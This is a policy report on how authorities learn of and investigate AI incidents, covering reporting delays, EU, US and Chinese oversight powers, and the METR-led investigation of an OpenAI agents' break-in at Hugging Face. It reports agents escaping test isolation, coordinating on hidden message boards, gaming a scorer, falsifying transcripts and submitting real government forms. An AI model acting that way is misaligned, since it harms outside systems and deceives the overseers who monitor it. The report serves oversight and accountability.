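The totals for the two lists are the same as before, but the true number of incidents is 800, twice the estimate. Well-known cases tend to reach both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Here the regulator could get the right answer by applying the formula to each row separately, since 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 and 70 × 40 / 4 = 700. With real incidents, it would have to guess which features make a case well known, and the estimate for little-known incidents would depend on only four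 shared cases.

The estimate can also be too high. If companies mostly report what happens in their own tests while journalists cover harm to consumers, the lists will share few incidents, which inflates the estimate. Poor matching also inflates it. If staff fail to recognise six of the 24 shared incidents because the descriptions differ, the estimate rises from 400 to 533. For the two lists of UK government AI that Das and Guha compared, the formula gives 135 × 133 / 6, or about 3,000 systems, which may well be too high for the same reason.

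Publicity is probably the larger problem for AI incidents, so a regulator with well-matched lists could treat 400 as a likely minimum. A third list from a different kind of source would help test this. Adding lists cannot account for incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as a breach that neither the victim nor the company has noticed.

### Two incidents disclosed months later

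In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September they emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saying they had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

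Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another four before it emailed the agency. The government added further delays. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not learn of it until nine days after the email arrived.

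OpenAI's models had reached four Australian government systems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October and outlined changes, including immediate incident reporting.

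The second case involved Anthropic, which had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

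A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident, like the one for car crashes, would have covered only the last four weeks of OpenAI's delay. A regulator would have to require companies to monitor their agents' actions as they happen to shorten the first eight weeks. Neither case caused the kind of severe harm that thresholds such as California's are meant to cover, and both victims depended on the company to tell them. The police could hardly have known that a model wrote the tip. Companies could send a short notice immediately and a full report later, and public agencies could give them a contact who reads messages at any hour.

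### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI learned of its most serious incident much sooner, partly because the victim had already noticed. In July 2026, the company was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to communicate and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

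| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared service |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; security staff rebuild the service, which erases the message board, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
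| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

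OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Rebuilding the service was a reasonable security measure, but it destroyed evidence, so records need copying before repairs begin. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour.

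OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Critics wanted more from OpenAI's report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said the report left open what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's report contained much more technical evidence.

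### Six days at OpenAI

Three outsiders examined the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis, which a small regulator would struggle to pay for itself.

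The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later.

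Only one two-day visit was originally planned. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, and later about 200 more. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. On a second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

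OpenAI then invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely agent. They estimate that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers a bit over 90% of activity on the board. Any regulator that receives records from a company could run a similar check if it has a second set of records to compare them with.

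The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, the investigators could not test whether changing the instructions or the task would change the agents' behavior.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents had quickly worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. Most of those that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer to help them fool it. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused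 to take part. In the handful of cases where an agent considered alerting a human, it didn't.

Early accounts described the break-in as an attempt to steal test answers. The investigators' findings suggest that the impossible tasks and the agents' ability to communicate also contributed, so better protection of the answers might not be enough to prevent a repeat. However, the investigators' breakdown of motives comes from an AI classification of 100 agents, which they had no time to check carefully.

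In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit, after their first search for deception had missed it. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments aimed at fooling the scorer. They found no larger falsification, but couldn't rule it out. An audit trail that detects later changes would not have helped, because these entries were false when they were written. An investigator would need separate records that the agents could not tamper with, such as network logs.

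The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident were based on the same model. The analyzing agents made errors and sometimes described other agents' conduct too charitably. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious file submission as routine. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them.

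OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some editing decisions. They stand by their findings, and disclosing this influence lets readers judge it. But an investigator with a legal right of access would have less need to consider future invitations.

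### How air-accident investigators work

In July, before its work at OpenAI began, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to test what caused the behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, so one investigation at a company's invitation won't be enough.

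At OpenAI, the researchers got interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but not the model or the training data. Air-accident investigators have a much stronger position:

| | Serious air accident | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | Usually the country where the accident happened, under international rules | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope | The investigating authority | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
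| Access to evidence | Legal access to the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records | Data that OpenAI agreed to supply |
| Influence over the report | Countries involved can comment on a draft; the authority decides | OpenAI could comment and remove non-public information |
| Time to publication | A final report within a year if possible, often longer | Four weeks after the agreement |

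Air accident investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave it to others to assign blame, which makes it easier for pilots and engineers to speak openly. Manufacturers take part because they know their aircraft best, but the investigating authority directs the work. An AI investigation would need the same help from the developer's engineers.

METR and Redwood were much faster, which matters when companies release new models every few months. A public authority could publish preliminary facts within weeks and continue investigating training and safeguards. If the law required companies to preserve the model and its test environment, investigators could also repeat the incident on isolated machines, which air investigators can't do with a crash. They could then change one condition at a time to find out which ones mattered.

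## What European Union law lets authorities see, and what it leaves out

Two laws give authorities in the European Union most of their access to AI systems in use. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI models and the systems that companies build on them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT joined that group in August 2026.

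The AI Act applies in stages. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these providers, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams, were due to start on the same day. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a law amending the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts. Most of the Act's record-keeping and reporting duties for finished products depend on these rules, so authorities must wait at least another year for them.

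Responsibility for enforcing the rules already in force depends on who developed the product. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including a screening tool that a vendor builds on another company's model. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint these authorities, but only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point was by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing.

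### Knowing what is deployed

The AI Act provides for a public EU database of high-risk systems. Before selling one, a provider has to enter the system's name, its purpose, a short description of how it works and the countries where it is available. Public bodies that use such a system also have to register, but private companies that use one don't. If a vendor sells CV-screening software to 500 private employers, the database would show the vendor and the product but none of the employers. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can read.

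No provider has to register before December 2027, and some may never have to. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply eventually. A screening tool that an employer bought in 2026 and never upgraded might never appear in the database. Providers can also decide that a product in a listed area isn't high-risk because it only performs a narrow preparatory task, much as US agencies can decide that a use isn't "high-impact". The Act doesn't cover military systems, as the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

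General chatbots are harder to classify under the Act. A recruiter who pastes two CVs into a chatbot to compare them is using it for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, even if the provider sells it only as a general assistant. An employer that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties, including registration, though many employers probably won't realise this.

The AI Office knows more about the underlying models. The European Commission says providers have to tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the Act doesn't require regular reports on which products run on a model, so the Office can know a model well without knowing that thousands of employers depend on it.

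### Logs and the limits of ChatGPT's designation

From December 2027, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically. Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months and hand them over to an authority that gives reasons for its request. Providers will also have to keep collecting data on how a product performs after sale, including data from customers.

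Six months is short for a discrimination case. If an applicant learns a year later that the software rejected most people with foreign names, the employer may already have deleted the logs. The Act also requires systems to log events that help to identify risks, but not to keep a full copy of every request and answer, so a surviving log may not contain enough to reproduce the decision.

An ordinary consumer chatbot has no such logging duty, but the DSA fills part of the gap for ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental well-being and elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add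 that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, publish an archive of the adverts in ChatGPT and give researchers a way to obtain data.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Many conversations never involve a web search, and it is unclear whether the new duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI also has to assess "related systems", which could include the rest of the chatbot. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages.

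The narrow reading would require OpenAI to examine how ChatGPT chooses sources for a question about an election, but not a teenager's nightly conversations about feeling worthless. It would leave out many of the conversations that pose the greatest risks to minors and mental well-being, so the wider reading better fits the purpose of the duties.

Other chatbots have no such designation. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, lists Google and Bing as the only other designated search engines. The designations therefore cover the AI answers in Google Search but not Anthropic's Claude.

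The Commission can demand information from a designated service, inspect its premises and order access to its databases and algorithms. It used these powers in January 2026 to order X to preserve documents about Grok. From January 2027, the Commission could ask OpenAI for statistics on ChatGPT in categories it chooses itself, which would avoid some of the problems with companies' own usage studies.

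### How vetted researchers obtain data

The DSA also lets vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved, obtain non-public data from designated services. They have to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections or discrimination, or check whether a company's measures against such a risk work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out most of the procedure:

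1. The researcher first checks whether public data would be enough, a step that Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, requires.
2. The researcher consults the company's catalogue of data and applies through an EU portal. The application has to show a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, the source of funding, adequate data security and why the project needs the data. The researcher also has to promise to publish the results free of charge.
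3. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or later if it gives reasons. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but its opinion doesn't bind the other one.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request that sets the dates and the form of access, such as a data transfer or a secure room. It also publishes a summary.
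5. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't hold the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide. The company can then ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline.
6. The company provides the data, along with documents that explain it.

Commercial interests alone don't justify a refusal, though they can lead to stricter conditions. If the company objects and uses the full time for mediation, the process can take nearly eight months. By then, a chatbot's provider may have replaced the model the researcher wanted to study.

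The portal opened on 28 October 2025. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, describes how they and a colleague applied that day for data from TikTok. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included posts that were public but hard to collect, posts that users had reported, and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

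The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. The team hadn't proved that they worked at universities, partly because they had sent documents in a language the Irish authority doesn't use officially. They also hadn't sufficiently documented their commercial independence, security, need for the data or what they would publish. Two of them had taken part in a pilot for this procedure. The team concluded that an application needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which will be difficult for small research groups.

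Few other applicants seem to have done better. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access, Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In notes from mid-September, Bruns still put the number of approvals at zero. But Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI answers. AlgorithmWatch may have applied without yet receiving any data, which would explain the difference.

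Now that ChatGPT has been designated, people who study chatbots can use this route. This partly fills the gap in the AI Act that Hartmann and colleagues had criticised. But journalists without a research post cannot use the procedure, and anyone who wants to compare ChatGPT with Google has to apply for each service separately. Bruns also reports that companies' data catalogues are superficial so far.

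Researchers and OpenAI may also disagree about what data researchers can request. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define "data", and that platforms prefer to interpret it as anonymous totals in ready-made datasets. Totals would show how often people ask ChatGPT about self-harm, but researchers would need the conversations themselves to judge the answers, and would probably have to read them in a secure room.

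### Testing without the company's help

The AI Act doesn't protect independent testers if a company closes their accounts. But EU product safety law lets national authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. The AI Office has the same powers over the products it supervises. An inspector could therefore open an account under another name, which a fair test requires.

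Authorities can already test products against the rules in force, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, but they can't yet test a CV-screening tool against the high-risk rules. A country that hasn't appointed its authority may have nobody to run the tests.

The DSA lets independent researchers, including those at nonprofits, demand data that a designated service already shows publicly. They apply directly to the company. The Commission has enforced this right by fining X, accepting binding commitments from AliExpress and, in October 2025, provisionally finding Meta and TikTok in breach, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) and the Commission's account of the May roundtable.

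The right is most useful for systems that publish their output, such as Grok when it replies to posts on X. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so public data will reveal little about how people use it.

### Inspecting general-purpose models

The AI Office can go much further with general-purpose models. Its powers form a sequence:

1. The Office talks to the provider about how it complies. The Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice".
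2. The Commission can formally request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
3. If the information isn't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.
4. The Commission can order the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
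5. It can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing to answer or giving misleading information.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The AI Act doesn't mention weights or the model's internal activity by name, so a provider could argue that an API is enough, even for audits that need deeper access.

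The only publicly reported uses of these powers so far are requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, revealed them in an interview two days later. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, as AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports.

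All of the companies work in AI, and they are spread across the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

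- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing the model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor use once a model is public.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some leading developers did not receive the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

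These questions are sensible because the answers could show, for example, whether other companies give evaluators more access than OpenAI gives Transluce. But the Commission didn't name the companies it asked, and outsiders will learn nothing from the answers unless it publishes at least a comparison. The requests come before any formal investigation. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

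The Commission's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows why compulsory access matters. Stan reports that the EU spent months seeking access to the model before getting it in June 2026. At the time, the EU could only request access. Since August it has been able to demand it, although a provider could still dispute how much access the Office needs.

### Who would carry out the inspections

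*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told Parliament the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, out of over 140 in the whole Office. Either number is small for a job that includes reading replies from dozens of companies and testing models that change every few months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

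The Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on specialist safety firms. This adds expertise quickly, but there are few such firms, and some also work with the companies under inspection.

With limited staff, the Office must also choose which risks to focus on. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns the Commission against spending all its effort on hacking and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wants the Office to avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators. The August letters covered security and copyright, and the published accounts don't mention discrimination.

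From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to give national inspectors full access to technical documents and to the data used for training and testing. Inspectors can see source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. Requiring other methods first protects trade secrets, but it could delay a case in which the fault lies in the code around the model.

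### The public summary of training data

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the largest sources. An author can learn from the summary that a company copied a certain website, but can't look up a particular book. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

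Euractiv reports that many developers have published only brief information or none. OpenAI says it is publishing summaries, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The Commission's August letters on copyright went to developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. These letters are the clearest example so far of the Commission following up on a specific gap that anyone could see.

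The AI Office can also ask for documents that describe the training data in more detail. It keeps no copy of the data and has no service for searching it, but it could request a search during an inquiry.

From December 2027, a national inspector could examine the data that a vendor used to train its CV-screening tool. If the tool's bias came from the general-purpose model it was built on, the vendor probably wouldn't have that model's training data. The inspector could then ask the AI Office to obtain the information from the model's provider. This would require two authorities and two companies to cooperate, and a job applicant might wait a long time for an answer.

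### Serious-incident reports

Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was severely disrupted. Serious incidents include violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider might have to report a screening tool that discriminates. The Act also requires providers to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the investigation. OpenAI erased its agents' message board while repairing a service, and a similar rule could help prevent such losses.

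These duties are tied to the high-risk rules, so they have no practical effect yet. They also leave out near misses, because they cover only incidents that led to harm. As with US crash reports, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the event.

Providers of the most advanced models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Most leading Western developers other than Meta have signed it.

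OpenAI has filed at least one report, after its agents took over an abandoned German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the report in September and said such reports have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take. He wouldn't say when the report had arrived, and without that date outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its reporting duty.

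### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the law because it happened during an internal test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. These may be the same requests as the August letters, since the topics Virkkunen listed match. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes the legal dispute that followed.

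The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, therefore argues that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, and that calling an escaped agent a product in service is "a bit of a stretch". cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* similarly concludes that the company had no clear duty to report, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

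A Commission official told Euronews that the Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Both sides can find some support in the Act. Its exclusion for testing does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, but it defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission can reasonably rely on that duty to ask how a company secures its tests. It is harder to find a duty to report an accident involving a model that the company never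 released.

Even the Commission's reading would leave large gaps. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal probably had no effect on the EU market, although it revealed a danger that Europeans share. An agent's failed attempt to escape would not be covered either. The Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, and the Act gives the AI Office no general right to be told about near misses in a laboratory. A short amendment requiring reports of any uncontrolled access to outside systems, at any stage of development, would settle the question better than years of litigation.

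### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has opened three channels that don't depend on a provider's willingness to report. Anyone can use the complaint tool to report a suspected violation by a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. People who work with providers can report violations securely through a whistleblower tool, and the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to them. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have their own channel, which they could use if the provider withheld information they needed. The Office treats all these reports as confidential.

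The whistleblower tool is probably most valuable for incidents in testing, since employees may be the only people outside management who know of them. The complaint tool is less helpful to a rejected job applicant, who would usually have to go to a national authority because the screening software came from a vendor. Until the high-risk rules start, the AI Act doesn't oblige the employer to tell applicants that it used such software, so many won't know they have anything to complain about.

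| Task | What authorities can see, and from when | Use by early December 2026 | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what is deployed | Advanced models in development, since August 2025; database of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers have notified the Commission of advanced models | Most private deployers; older systems that don't change |
| See how it is used | Logs of high-risk systems, from December 2027; ChatGPT data under the DSA, from January 2027 | Questions to developers about how they monitor use; 49 researcher applications by May | Possibly ChatGPT conversations without a search; chatbots that the DSA doesn't designate |
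| Test its behaviour | Products bought under a cover identity, already possible for the rules in force; public platform data | Fine against X and commitments from AliExpress over public data | Private conversations; testers have no protection under the AI Act |
| Inspect the model | Documents, evaluations and model access for general-purpose models, since August 2026 | Information requests to more than 30 companies | How deep the access goes is unsettled |
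| Trace the training data | Public summaries, since August 2025 for new models; data behind high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Copyright questions to more than 30 companies | Individual books, photos and records |
| Learn of incidents | Serious incidents with advanced models, since August 2025; with high-risk systems, from December 2027 | OpenAI's report on the German wiki | Near misses; possibly accidents in internal tests |

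## What the United States, the United Kingdom and China let authorities see

The United States has no general AI law, so authorities use consumer protection law, a few state and city laws, and promises from companies. In the United Kingdom, regulators have strong powers in narrow fields, but the AI testing institute has no legal powers. Companies in China have to file details of many public AI services with the state before launch, but the public sees very little of what they file.

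### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to produce documents and send people to testify. It sent such orders to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Each order is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the investigation began that summer. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received the same demand, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

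The FTC can act only against conduct that may be unfair or deceptive. An agent that breaks into a website during an internal test hasn't misled a customer, so investigators may need to connect the incident to something the company told the public. This is probably why they asked for marketing materials. If a company advertised its safeguards as reliable while its own records showed that they often failed, the FTC could call the advertising deceptive.

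A company can ask the FTC to narrow an order, and if it still refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court to enforce it. The documents a company hands over stay confidential unless they come out in a lawsuit or a settlement. A settlement can also let the FTC monitor a company for longer, since its orders often require regular outside assessments for up to 20 years.

Another FTC power is better suited to routine monitoring. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can make companies answer questions without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, asking how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and monitor that harm. It could use the same power to request usage figures in categories it chooses.

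Courts have sometimes given access to more data than any agency has. In January 2026, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI upheld an order requiring the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. That is 20 times the size of WildChat, and the conversations come from ordinary customers. But only the lawyers and experts in the case can read them, and they are looking for copied articles.

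### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is not legally binding. Since the audit reports go to each company's board, federal agencies may never see them.

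The White House asked for more after a mishap at Anthropic. A model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

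The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It described this as a national security obligation, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A company that stayed silent would probably face political pressure, which can be considerable, but not a fine.

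A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines much more clearly what to report. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if a hostile user tricked the agent into misbehaving. The visa applications and the break-in at Hugging Face would both seem to meet this definition. The agencies also want reports of near misses, and they advise companies to preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with.

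Companies have a reason to hesitate before they report, because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force, and a frank account of a failure could reach the agency that is investigating them. According to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), the task force urged federal agencies in November to give companies that report incidents in good faith at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility. That recommendation concerned companies hit by AI-driven attacks, and it is unclear whether a developer would benefit if its own agent had caused the incident.

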